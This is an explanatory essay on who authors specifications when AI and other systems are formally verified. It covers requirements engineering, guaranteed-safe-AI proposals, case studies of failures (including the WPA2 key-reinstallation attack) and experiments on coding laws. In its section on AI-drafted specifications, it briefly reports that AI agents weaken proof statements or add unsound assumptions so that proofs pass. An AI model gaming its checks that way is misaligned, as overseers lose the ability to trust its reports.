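# Who writes the specification when an AI system is formally verified

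## What a verified guarantee claims and where the specification comes in

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a written description of correct behaviour. A proof covers every input and every sequence of events within its assumptions, while testing checks only the inputs that engineers try. This makes verification attractive for flight controllers, medical devices and the cores of operating systems, where one missed case can kill someone or crash all the software running on the system. Researchers now want the same assurance for AI systems and for the software that AI systems write.

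The written description is the system's specification. It states precisely, usually in logic, what the system itself must do or avoid. Someone has to write it, and although a computer can check every step of the proof, it does not check whether the specification captures what people need. When a hospital buys a "formally verified" monitoring system, the guarantee is that the system meets a particular specification, provided that particular assumptions about the world hold. How useful that guarantee is depends largely on who chose the specification and the assumptions, and on what those people knew or left out.

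### Requirements, specifications and the world in between

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with working out what a system is for. Much of its vocabulary comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who had set out to work on formal methods. Zave recalls in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood the basic issues better. Their 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", set out the framework, and in 2000 they worked with Carl and Elsa Gunter to condense it into a short reference model.

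The framework turns on a difference of grammatical mood. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that takes its definitions from the 1997 paper, separates statements about how the environment is, whatever the machine does, from statements about how someone would like it to be because of the machine. A domain assumption is a statement of fact about the world. A requirement is a wish about the world. A specification is a wish too, but one that the machine can carry out directly. One line connects them:

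W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The turnstile, ⊢, means that the right side can be proved from the left. If the world is as W describes and the machine behaves as S describes, then R is met.

Take an invented case, an AI system that watches patients on a hospital ward.

- R: when a patient's blood oxygen falls below 90 per cent, a nurse reaches the bedside within four minutes.
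- S: when the sensor reading falls below 90 per cent, the system sends an alert to the duty nurse's pager within ten seconds.
- W: the reading drops when the patient's oxygen does; the pager sounds within twenty seconds of the alert; the nurse arrives within three minutes of the sound.

The delays add up to three and a half minutes, so R follows with half a minute to spare. The proof is sound, and a machine could check it.

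Suppose that at night one nurse covers two wards and takes six minutes to arrive. W is then false, and a patient waits. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem, because every step is correct. Or suppose that W holds at all hours, but a nurse on this ward may not start treatment without a doctor. The proof is still correct, but R is the wrong goal, because the patients needed treatment within four minutes and R only ensures that a nurse comes.

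If W and S contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, including R, so the proof is worthless. Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, conclude that nobody can claim real verification or validation on such a basis. A computer can often find a contradiction, but it cannot find out that the night shift is short of staff.

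Authors often write rules like S in temporal logic, a formal language for order and time. The ward rule looks like this:

□ (low → ◇≤10s alert)

The box means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with its limit means "at some point within the next ten seconds". The whole formula means that whenever the reading is below 90 per cent, an alert goes out within ten seconds.

A system that pages the nurse every ten seconds, all night, about every patient satisfies the formula, because the formula doesn't limit alerts when readings are normal. A nurse paged that often will soon stop responding, and then the three-minute assumption in W fails. S therefore permits behaviour that breaks an assumption the proof depends on. If someone explained the rule in English, a nurse would probably spot this gap sooner than a logician would.

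### Verification and validation

Verification shows that the system meets its specification, for example that the ward software sends its alerts in time. Validation checks whether the specification, the assumptions and the requirement are the right ones, which proof alone cannot establish. For the ward software, someone has to time the nurses at night and ask the patients what they are waiting for.

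Engineers often summarize the distinction as building the system right versus building the right system. Kannan and Salado find this slogan too imprecise to reason with, so they redefine the two concepts in a formal logic of knowledge and belief. (They use "needs" for desired outcomes and "requirements" for desired functions of the system, so their "requirement" is close to what Zave and Jackson call a specification.) Their most useful distinction here is between a person's problem and the written model of that problem. R is itself a document, so validation has to look beyond its wording, "a nurse within four minutes", to the need behind it. For Kannan and Salado, the ultimate test is success in the field, and evidence of that is available only once the system is in use.

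### The same structure in "guaranteed safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a family of methods for AI that share much of this structure. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

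The world model corresponds to W, and the verifier checks the entailment that the turnstile symbol stands for. The safety specification fits less neatly, because Dalrymple and colleagues often want it to cover outcomes in the world as well as the system's outputs. That puts it closer to R than to S, as in "no patient with low oxygen waits more than four minutes" instead of "an alert goes out within ten seconds". The proof then covers the step from S to R, but the world model has to include nurses. People are hard to model both accurately and legibly, so they suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against all of them. If the model allowed the nurse to take anywhere from one to six minutes, the proof would fail, and that failure might be the most useful result of the exercise.

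Uncertainty about the world model also limits what a proof can guarantee about the real world. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy that satisfies the specification for n steps in the model then has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of satisfying it in the real world. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37 per cent, even though the proof is certain within the model.

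Under the paper's definition of a guaranteed safe system, the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, "ideally" settled by collective deliberation. The paper concentrates on the technical side and gives no procedure for that deliberation. It does acknowledge that some specifications are much harder to write than others. Engineers routinely write them for automated controllers, but a chatbot rule such as "Never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed model of the world and an agreed meaning for "harmful", whose edge cases people dispute.

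### Cheap proofs

For decades, most of the effort in formal verification went into the proof. The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a Unix-style kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days with the help of AI agents, including the time to build the proof framework. The two teams proved different things about different kernels, so the comparison is rough, but verification is clearly getting faster. The benchmark in *Vero* (2026) supplies the specifications, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3 per cent of them when it had to write both the code and the proof.

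A proof checker checked Kaashoek and Zeldovich's 1.6 million lines of proof code, so they did not need to inspect it themselves. They did have to get the top-level theorem right, and they were heavily involved in designing the layers of specification beneath it. The theorem concerns what appears on the console. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a fixed set of errors. It may also print nothing, because the theorem does not require any output. The proof also does not rule out data leaking from one program to another. Kaashoek and Zeldovich state both limits openly, but a reader would not guess either from the words "verified kernel" alone. The project also exposed an error in W, in the formal model of the RISC-V processor. Specialists had written and published that model, and RISC-V International, the body behind the processor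 standard, had adopted it.

Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove. They critique a project in which Anthropic and the company Theorem reused existing test programs as specifications for open-source libraries. They illustrate the problem with a small example library that hands out data in chunks. The test program opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it, and a proof shows that this program never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. Yet a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end of the data. The proof is correct but doesn't rule out this bug, because the specification never included a second read.

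*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the change to the leading AI models of late 2025, and concludes that reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever. The same thinking now shapes Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency). In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, Ammann writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is whatever a user must accept without proof.

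The programme had already changed its plans by then. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that in November 2025 the programme stopped a funding round for specialised AI systems because David Dalrymple, then its director, expected general-purpose models to gain many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into a broader toolkit for modelling and proof.

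### Who counts as an author

Writing a specification involves several jobs, which different people may do. Suppose a senior nurse on a hospital ward tells the developers that staff must know "straight away" when a patient's oxygen drops. An engineer turns this requirement into a formula, choosing figures the nurse didn't mention, 90 per cent and ten seconds. The hospital's safety officer then approves the document, perhaps without being able to read the logic. Because each did only part of the work, each can say in good faith that someone else wrote the rule if it later proves wrong.

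Ammann's thesis sets separate goals for the tools for each job. Elicitation tools would help people articulate what they want, including knowledge that is tacit or spread across several parties. Authoring tools would let people and AI systems move back and forth between informal intent and formal text. Auditing tools would help whoever has to approve the result by revealing hidden assumptions and counterexamples, which are specific sequences of events that break a rule. Ammann also wants research on how groups of stakeholders could deliberate over acceptable risk.

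Four broad groups of people might fill these roles. Developers know what the system can sense and do. Domain experts, such as the nurse, know the setting well enough to judge whether W is true. Regulators can make a rule binding on every hospital at once. Affected people bear the consequences of the system's behaviour whether or not they use it. On the ward, they are the patients and their families, who are most likely to notice that R is the wrong goal. One person can belong to more than one group, and a specification usually draws on several groups.

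AI models now draft specifications too. They can write formulas quickly, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect them to help with content as well, by suggesting and criticising specifications and generating cases in which two candidate versions differ. That last use looks especially promising because people can often judge a concrete case when they cannot judge a formula.

The drafts need checking, however. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, often omit important behaviours and allow states that the real system never reaches. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that agents tend to weaken the statement they have to prove, or add an unsound assumption, if that lets the proof succeed. An agent that both drafts and proves the specification can therefore succeed by making the specification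 easier, and the proof checker will not detect this. The same paper recommends that a human expert own the specification and audit each formal statement. This advice comes from scientific computing, where someone usually knows what the theorem should be, but there may be no such person on a hospital ward.

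## Systems that met their specification and still failed people

An airliner's braking logic, the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2, San Francisco's method of assigning children to schools and the UK's scoring method for offering donated livers all met their specifications and still failed people. Only WPA2 and the school method came with mathematical proofs. Aviation authorities had certified the airliner, and the liver score had met a statistical objective, which are weaker forms of assurance. This section includes both because, as with the proven systems, the trouble came from something the specification left out.

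In each case it helps to know who wrote the specification, what anyone had established about the system, who was harmed, and whether the fault lay in the domain assumptions (W), the specification (S) or the requirement (R). Any judgment about whether another author would have caught the fault is partly a guess, because an omission looks obvious once it has hurt someone.

### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died, and 51 people were seriously injured.

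Airbus's engineers had designed the braking logic around a real danger. Ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift) and reverse thrust both shorten a landing, but either can bring an aircraft down if it comes on in flight. R was therefore that they should work on the ground and never in the air. A computer has no direct way to detect "on the ground", so the engineers inferred it from sensors on the two main landing gears:

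- The spoilers extend if a load of at least 6,300 kilograms compresses the shock absorber on each side, or if the wheels on both sides turn faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if the load compresses both shock absorbers.

This logic was certified, though nobody had claimed a formal proof of it, and at Warsaw it worked as designed. The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew the approach about 20 knots fast, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They banked to the right against a crosswind, so the right gear touched first, 770 metres along the runway. The left gear came down nine seconds and 755 metres later. Until then, both conditions for the spoilers were false, because each needs the left gear as well as the right, and the crew could not override the lock. Once both gears were down, 1,275 metres of runway remained. The wheel brakes, which depended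 on a separate wheel-speed condition, took about four more seconds to start working. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

The fault lay in the assumptions about the world, W. The braking logic depended on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway always presses on both gears or spins both sets of wheels, and for nine seconds that was false. The requirement, R, was reasonable, and the software followed the specification, S. The investigators mainly blamed the crew, who landed with a tailwind well above the aircraft's limit when they could still have abandoned the landing and tried again. The investigators also listed the braking logic as something that limited what the crew could do.

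Pilots routinely lower one wing into a crosswind, and wet runways are common, so an airline pilot could probably have said when the aircraft might be on the ground while one of these signals was still off. Airbus had plenty of pilots to ask, but that was evidently not enough. Somebody also had to write the assumption down and ask the pilots to look for cases where it failed. Even then, the fix would not have been simple, because a rule that needs a signal from only one landing gear makes it easier for the spoilers to deploy in flight.

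### The Wi-Fi handshake

Engineers on a committee of the IEEE, a standards body, specified WPA2, which encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key, in what is called the four-way handshake. Academic researchers proved the handshake secure in 2005. Vanhoef (2017) explains in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that they had shown the negotiated key stays secret. Vanhoef notes that the encryption protocol that uses the key also had a security proof, and for over a decade nobody found an attack apart from guessing passwords.

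The attack that Vanhoef published in 2017, known as KRACK, contradicts neither proof. It exploits what happens when a message goes missing:

1. After the third message, the device installs the key and starts numbering its packets from the beginning. The encryption is safe only if no packet number occurs twice under the same key.
2. The device confirms with the fourth message. If the router does not receive it, the router sends the third message again.
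3. The device then installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering.

An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore force the device to repeat packet numbers. This matters because the encryption combines each packet P with a stream of bits K, which depends only on the key and the packet number. The encrypted packet is C = P ⊕ K, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and marks where they differ. If two packets share a number, they share K, and K cancels out:

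C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Network traffic contains many predictable packets. An attacker who can guess P₁ can work out P₂ without learning the key, so the theorem about the key remains true even though the attacker can read messages.

People on supposedly protected networks bore the risk. Actual victims are harder to identify here than in the other cases, because eavesdropping leaves few traces.

The requirement (R), that outsiders cannot read the traffic, was the right goal, but nobody had proved that the system met it. The encryption proof assumed, as part of W, that packet numbers never repeat. Only the handshake could make that assumption true, but the property researchers had proved for the handshake did not include installing a key only once. Both proofs were sound, and the fault was in the specification (S), which lacked a rule against installing a key more than once.

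Asking Wi-Fi users would not have helped, but an engineer who writes the software inside phones and laptops knows that routers resend lost messages, and might well have asked what happens to the packet count when they do. Researchers later built a formal model of WPA2 in which the attacker can exploit repeated numbers. Without countermeasures, the KRACK attacks appear in the model. The researchers proved that with some of the countermeasures Vanhoef and his co-author Piessens had suggested, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. Formal methods could therefore find the attack once somebody had thought to include resent messages and repeated numbers in the model.

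### School assignment in San Francisco

In 2011 San Francisco's school district began asking families to rank any schools they liked, and an algorithm matched children to seats. Economists had developed the algorithm and proved some of its properties, while the district set the goals and decided which children had priority. The district's policy named three main goals: to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved students in the same schools, to give fair access to opportunities, and to be transparent at every stage.

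The district used a variant of an algorithm called Top Trading Cycles. In its basic form it goes like this:

1. Match every student with their favourite school that still has seats, and every school with the student who has the highest priority there.
2. Follow these links from student to school to student until they form a loop. Give every student in the loop the seat they wanted, and remove those students and seats.
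3. Repeat with whoever is left.

As a result, no family can get a better school by submitting a false ranking, a property economists call "strategy-proofness". The assignment is also "efficient", meaning that no student could move to a school they prefer without another student losing out.

Neither property concerns racial isolation. Connecting the theorems to the district's goals requires many assumptions about families, and in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) traced the problems to those assumptions. They interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions and analysed the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017.

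The priority rule for underserved neighbourhoods worked in a narrow sense, since 96 per cent of the children who qualified for it got their first choice, against 58 per cent of the rest. But the children with priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45.0 per cent of third-graders met expectations in English, compared with 57.2 per cent at the schools other children attended. Getting a first choice helps less when a family cannot reach the better schools. One parent without a car described how, on a bad day, they could not get a kindergartner with special needs uphill in the rain to a suggested school. Families with priority also ranked fewer schools, 5.5 on average against 11.6 for other families, though Robertson and colleagues point out that they may have ranked fewer simply because they were confident of getting in.

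The theorem about honest rankings ran into a different problem, because it is about incentives and parents act on what they believe. None of the 13 felt they clearly understood the algorithm, which parents call "the lottery" although chance only breaks ties. "It could be bingo in the background for all I know," one said. Another had heard from some parents to list as many schools as possible and from others to list just two. A family that doesn't know or trust the theorem will keep strategising, and the families with the most free time can do more of it.

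In December 2018 the school board voted to replace the system. It had found widespread dissatisfaction among parents, and segregation had risen since the algorithm was introduced. Many schools had become more segregated than their neighbourhoods, which housing alone does not easily explain, though the timing alone does not show that the algorithm caused the rise.

Most of this is a fault in W, because the designers assumed that all families could research, reach and rank schools on equal terms. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, go further and argue that satisfying individual preferences may be the wrong objective when good schools are scarce, and may even hold back social justice. If they are right, R was also wrong, at least in the version used in the mathematics.

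Poorer parents could plausibly have caught the false assumptions, since they lived with the bus routes and the hills, but they can be hard to reach. Robertson and colleagues recruited through online parenting groups and acknowledge that they heard too little from low-income, Black and Hispanic families. Of the 12 parents who gave their details, one had a low income and all lived in a household with at least one university degree. A district that consulted parents in the same way would also have heard too little from these families.

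A better-informed second attempt did not settle the matter either. From 2019, researchers worked with the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) to simulate alternatives. They concluded that no policy beats the others on every goal, a conclusion Roth (2026) reprints in *School choice in San Francisco*. Dividing the city into zones, with some seats reserved, spreads disadvantaged pupils more evenly and keeps schools close to home, but it reduces choice. Citywide choice with reserved seats and priority by distance can cut segregation further, but it makes assignments harder for families to predict. The board adopted zones in December 2020, according to SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy*. The district then missed its planned start date, as its *April 2025 Update* (2025) announced, and kept citywide choice for 2026–27.

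On 13 October 2026 the board changed direction again and voted 5–2 to assign children to schools by neighbourhood. Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, reports that 48 per cent of nearly 3,000 people who answered a district survey thought this option would meet their needs, while 72 per cent thought so of an alternative that kept more choice. Supporters on the board argued that the lottery favours families with time to navigate it and lets a few children escape weak schools without improving those schools. Parents at the meeting worried that less choice would hurt poorer families most, and Boehm (2026), in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, found that parents expected to dislike the replacement even more than the lottery. The final vote is due on 13 April 2027, and SFUSD (2026) plans to start with children who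 enrol in 2028–29, about ten years after the board first voted to drop the algorithm.

### The liver score

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced a national scheme for offering livers. For most patients, the scheme uses a Transplant Benefit Score. According to the charity British Liver Trust, a computer calculates a score for each patient on the waiting list whenever a suitable liver becomes available, and the liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score.

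Statisticians and liver specialists wrote this specification. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* credits its statisticians and working groups of its Liver Advisory Group. NHS Blood and Transplant also lists discussions with stakeholders and a consensus conference, which concluded that a benefit-based scheme was the most appropriate. The finished score combined 21 facts about the recipient with 7 about the donor.

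The score is the difference between how long the patient is predicted to live with this liver and how long without it. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the designers built a statistical model for each prediction. The designers then simulated several ways of ranking patients on a separate set of records and compared the deaths on the waiting list and the years of life under each. These simulations were decent evidence for the scheme, though not proof. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* notes that follow-up studies confirmed that the scheme saves more lives than the one before it. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the short term, and the death rate evened out across age groups.

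The trouble came from a limit on how far ahead the score looks. When the designers set it up they lacked longer-term data, so they counted survival after a transplant only up to five years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, objects that this underestimates the benefit for younger people. Two invented patients show why, if one treats the predictions as exact numbers of years:

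| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Gain over a lifetime | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 35 | 32 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Aged 60 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The younger patient would gain more than three times as many years, but the older one gets the liver. Because of the limit, most people who receive a transplant are close to the maximum, so the ranking depends mainly on who would die soonest without one, and older patients tend to die sooner. The effect in the real scheme is large. A 2024 modelling study, which PSC Support quotes, found that some older patients who were not ill enough to meet the minimum listing criteria had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe and urgent disease.

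The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, had learned by accident that the score existed and would decide her fate. In the patient organisations' statement, a patient who had a transplant at 39 describes waiting more than three years, too ill to work: "I wasn't living; I was existing." People with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties, commonly report long waits.

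Whether W or R was at fault depends on how R is defined. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page lists the aims as gaining more years of life from donated livers and having fewer people die waiting. If R is the first aim, the fault is in W, because the designers had to assume that the gain over five years is a fair guide to the gain over a lifetime. If R is instead "the most life gained within five years", the scheme met it, and R is a poor goal. The patients' other main complaint is about R on either reading. The score counted only survival, so people whose illness made life barely tolerable but was not about to kill them had to wait.

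A 30-year-old patient who saw the table above would surely have objected to it, without needing any statistics. The designers knew about the five-year limit, since they had chosen it, but they may not have had anyone with a reason to ask who would lose by it. Still, patients would not all write the same specification. Older patients gained from the rule, and a panel made up mostly of people in their sixties might have approved it.

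Criticism in the medical press began with *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter by Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) that called for transparency. The scheme's managers adjusted the algorithm to correct an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer, and a full review followed. According to PSC Support's *NLOS* statement, the review's draft recommendations of September 2025 were to stop counting age as an unadjusted variable, include quality of life in a needs-based score, and allow patients to appeal. PSC Support also complained that changes agreed earlier had not been made for more than five years. By December 2025 the review was complete, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 letter, as one of two people who would lead the changes. In July 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant's website still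 described the benefit score as the method in use.

### Looking for bugs in verified systems

These four cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because they are well known for going wrong and nobody has counted the comparable systems that caused no trouble. The mix of faults also depends on which cases are chosen, and would be different if the Boeing 737 MAX and Amsterdam's welfare model replaced two of them.

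Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) came closer to a fair test in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay in agreement although messages get lost and machines crash. They took three that came with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and searched them for bugs by reading the code and testing it. They found 16:

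- Eleven were in the "shim", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system.
- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools.

Some of these bugs could crash servers or return wrong results. In Chapar, for example, the network could deliver the same packet twice, which the verified code assumed would never happen. One of the specification bugs was an omission much like the one in WPA2. IronFleet's developers meant it to carry out each request exactly once, but its top-level specification did not require that, so the proof did not establish it.

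The same search also produced the best evidence in favour of proof. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the machines reach agreement. Such bugs are common in unverified distributed systems, even mature ones, so the proofs appear to have worked for the protocols they covered.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and a search by reading and testing can miss bugs. But as in the Warsaw and Wi-Fi cases, most of the problems arose where the proof relied on an assumption about something outside it. The findings also bear on who should have been involved, since patients or parents could not have found the duplicated-packet bug in Chapar, but another engineer did. Fonseca and colleagues later built a testing toolkit aimed at such assumptions, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

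### Diagnosing a new failure

The relation W, S ⊢ R means that the requirement (R) follows from the assumptions about the world (W) and the specification (S), so it can help identify why a system failed people. If the relation was proved and R still failed, either the system broke a rule in S or an assumption in W was false. If S and W both held and R still failed, nobody had proved the relation, and S is probably missing a rule. If R held and people still suffered, R was the wrong goal.

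Often the first job is to write down W and R, because the original authors never did. The school assignment and the liver score each fit two rows of the table, so it is worth checking every row even after finding a match.

| Question to ask | If the answer is yes, look at | Examples | Who might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system break one of its own rules? | The code or the verification tool. The specification may be fine. | The two tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found | Engineers who test the finished system |
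| Was a domain assumption false at the time? | W | Warsaw: a landing on one gear. San Francisco: families without the time or transport to choose freely. Liver score: five years standing in for a lifetime. Chapar: duplicated packets. | People who know the setting at first hand, such as pilots, parents, patients or network engineers |
| Did the rules and the assumptions all hold, but the requirement fail? | S, for a missing rule | WPA2: no rule against installing a key twice | Engineers who build the neighbouring parts |
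| Did the requirement hold while people were still harmed? | R | Liver score: no weight for quality of life. San Francisco: satisfied preferences as the goal. | The people affected |

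## How much the result depends on who writes the specification

To test how much a specification depends on who writes it, researchers can give several people the same rule, ask each to formalise it, and compare the results before anything has gone wrong. This is fairer than saying after a failure that a pilot or a patient would have written a better rule. Researchers have done this with a speed limit, a bankruptcy statute and parts of copyright, contract and criminal law, and the versions often differed a great deal. All the participants were human, so these differences do not include the mistakes that AI translators make.

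Two authors may write different specifications because the instructions left something open, because one knows something the other doesn't, or because they want different outcomes despite knowing the same facts. In the first case, two authors of the same kind would disagree just as much, so a difference alone doesn't show that the choice of author matters. Clearer instructions should shrink a difference caused by vagueness, and training or a well-informed colleague should shrink one caused by ignorance. A difference that remains after both probably reflects what the authors want.

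### One speed limit, 52 programs

Programs written to enforce the same speed limits can produce very different results, even though a car is either above the limit or it isn't. In "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to each write a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets, using the recorded speed of one car over an hour-long commute and the limits along its route. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

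Suppose, for example, that the speed limit is 50 miles per hour and a sensor taking one reading a second records 49, 51, 52, 51, 50, 49, 51, 56, 57 and 49.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above 50 | 6 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above 50 | 2 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above 55 | 1 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above 60 | 0 |

A verifier could prove that each program follows its rule. Under the rule that produces six tickets, a sensor that took ten readings a second would produce about sixty for the same driving.

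Legislators never had to choose between these rules because they expected police officers to enforce the speed limit. An officer with a speed gun sees a car for only a moment and, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), usually lets drivers exceed the limit by five or ten miles per hour. Some tolerance makes practical sense, because the test car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

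The researchers also varied the instructions. One group had to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent. A third worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. The tickets varied less in the third group, so vague instructions explain much of the spread. They still varied, however, so even careful instructions left the programmers some choices.

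The experiment cannot show whether police officers or motorists would have written different rules, because all the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point. There is one hint that their position mattered. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report of the researchers' talk, mentions that someone later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she would accept it only if she could build in an exception for herself. They had written rules they would not want applied to themselves, perhaps because they were completing an assignment and nobody had asked them to think as drivers.

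The researchers concluded that somebody with the authority to make rules should settle such details, not whichever contractor writes the code. The problem also occurs outside experiments. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2023) examined the software for French housing benefits and found programming choices with political consequences that had gone unnoticed.

### Training authors to agree

If vagueness is the main problem, people who share a method should write similar specifications. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) tests this on the Australian Copyright Act and compares the results with an earlier experiment on much the same sections. In both experiments, people translated the Act into a formal logic of obligations and permissions. They first defined "atoms", basic statements such as "copyright subsists in the work", and then combined them into if–then rules.

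In the earlier experiment, three experienced coders first coded some sections alone. Then they met to agree on a list of atoms and coded other sections separately. In the later experiment, two groups of four students learned a step-by-step method for turning sentences into atoms and rules. They coded some sections while the researchers monitored them, then others without help. The table shows how closely the versions matched, first exactly as written and then after the researchers reconciled differences in wording.

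| Authors and conditions | Atoms, as written | Rules, as written | Atoms, reconciled | Rules, reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coders, alone | 4% | 0% | 40% | 17% |
| Three coders, after agreeing on atoms | 58% | 1% | 85% | 39% |
| Two trained groups, without help | 47% | 18% | 58% | 38% |
| Two trained groups, monitored | 89% | 87% | over 97% | over 97% |

The figures for the rules as written exaggerate the disagreement, since two coders who give the same idea different names count as disagreeing. The reconciled figures are fairer but still low for people who worked alone. Some of the remaining differences could affect a legal outcome. For example, the Act allows "fair dealing" with a work for "research or study". One of the three coders made this a single condition, while another separated research from study, as an Australian court had done.

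Monitoring appears to have helped a great deal, but the students coded different sections with and without it. The exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news, which they coded without help, are probably harder to define precisely than the sections they coded under supervision. Some of the students also struggled with the structure of the rules, and none were native English speakers. A more basic limitation is that the researchers measured agreement, and two groups with the same teacher can agree on the same mistake.

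*Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) did check for mistakes, and its results are more encouraging. Fourteen people coded seven Italian legal texts and a set of invented cases. A reasoning program then worked out the legal consequences, and the researchers counted the cases coded wrongly. The error rate averaged 6 per cent, and most corrections were quick. The researchers conclude that legal coding is reliable.

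However, Cristani and colleagues had chosen these fourteen participants from about thirty volunteers for having coded a trial text correctly, and participants could correct their work after others had reviewed it. The same people coded both the laws and the cases, and Cristani and colleagues expect the error rate to rise if different people do each job. The study therefore shows what screened authors can achieve with training and review, but not how an ordinary project team would do.

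Even these authors disagreed about one of the cases. Mario, after years of abuse by his brother Alberto, buys arsenic and poisons him. Under the Italian rules in the experiment, causing a death carries at least 21 years in prison, and using poison or planning the killing raises the penalty to life. One participant argued that the abuse amounted to provocation, which might offset the use of poison but probably not the planning. Others disagreed. Everyone did agree that a woman who bought knives over the telephone, on condition that she could test them first, had made a contract of sale. More training in logic would not settle how much the years of abuse should count in Mario's favour, because that is a moral and legal judgment that another author could reasonably make differently.

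### Adding a lawyer to the team

The usual advice for software that applies the law is to put a lawyer on the team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this advice in *Code-ifying the Law* by giving fifteen teams the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code. Each team had to build an online tool where people answer questions about their debts and learn how the excerpt applies. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and each of the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had professional legal experience.

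The excerpt covers debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy. They include debts from fraud, family support such as alimony, and some educational debts, unless repaying an educational debt would cause "undue hardship". It is perfectly clear to lawyers that a court considers each debt separately, so someone with all three kinds needs three answers.

Only two of the fifteen tools handled this correctly, one from the nine teams without a lawyer and one from the six with a lawyer. These numbers are too small to show whether legal knowledge helps a little, but it was plainly not enough on its own. Several teams of computer scientists misread the excerpt as letting a fraudster escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One pair noticed that this "doesn't seem right" but thought the text meant it. Other teams built tools that stopped asking questions as soon as a user mentioned child support,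 so a parent with student loans might never learn that a court could cancel the loans.

The law students mostly understood the law, but errors arose when they explained it to their programmer partners. Their outlines and flowcharts often did not cover a person with several kinds of debt, so the programmers guessed. In one team, the law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team left the tool unchanged. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

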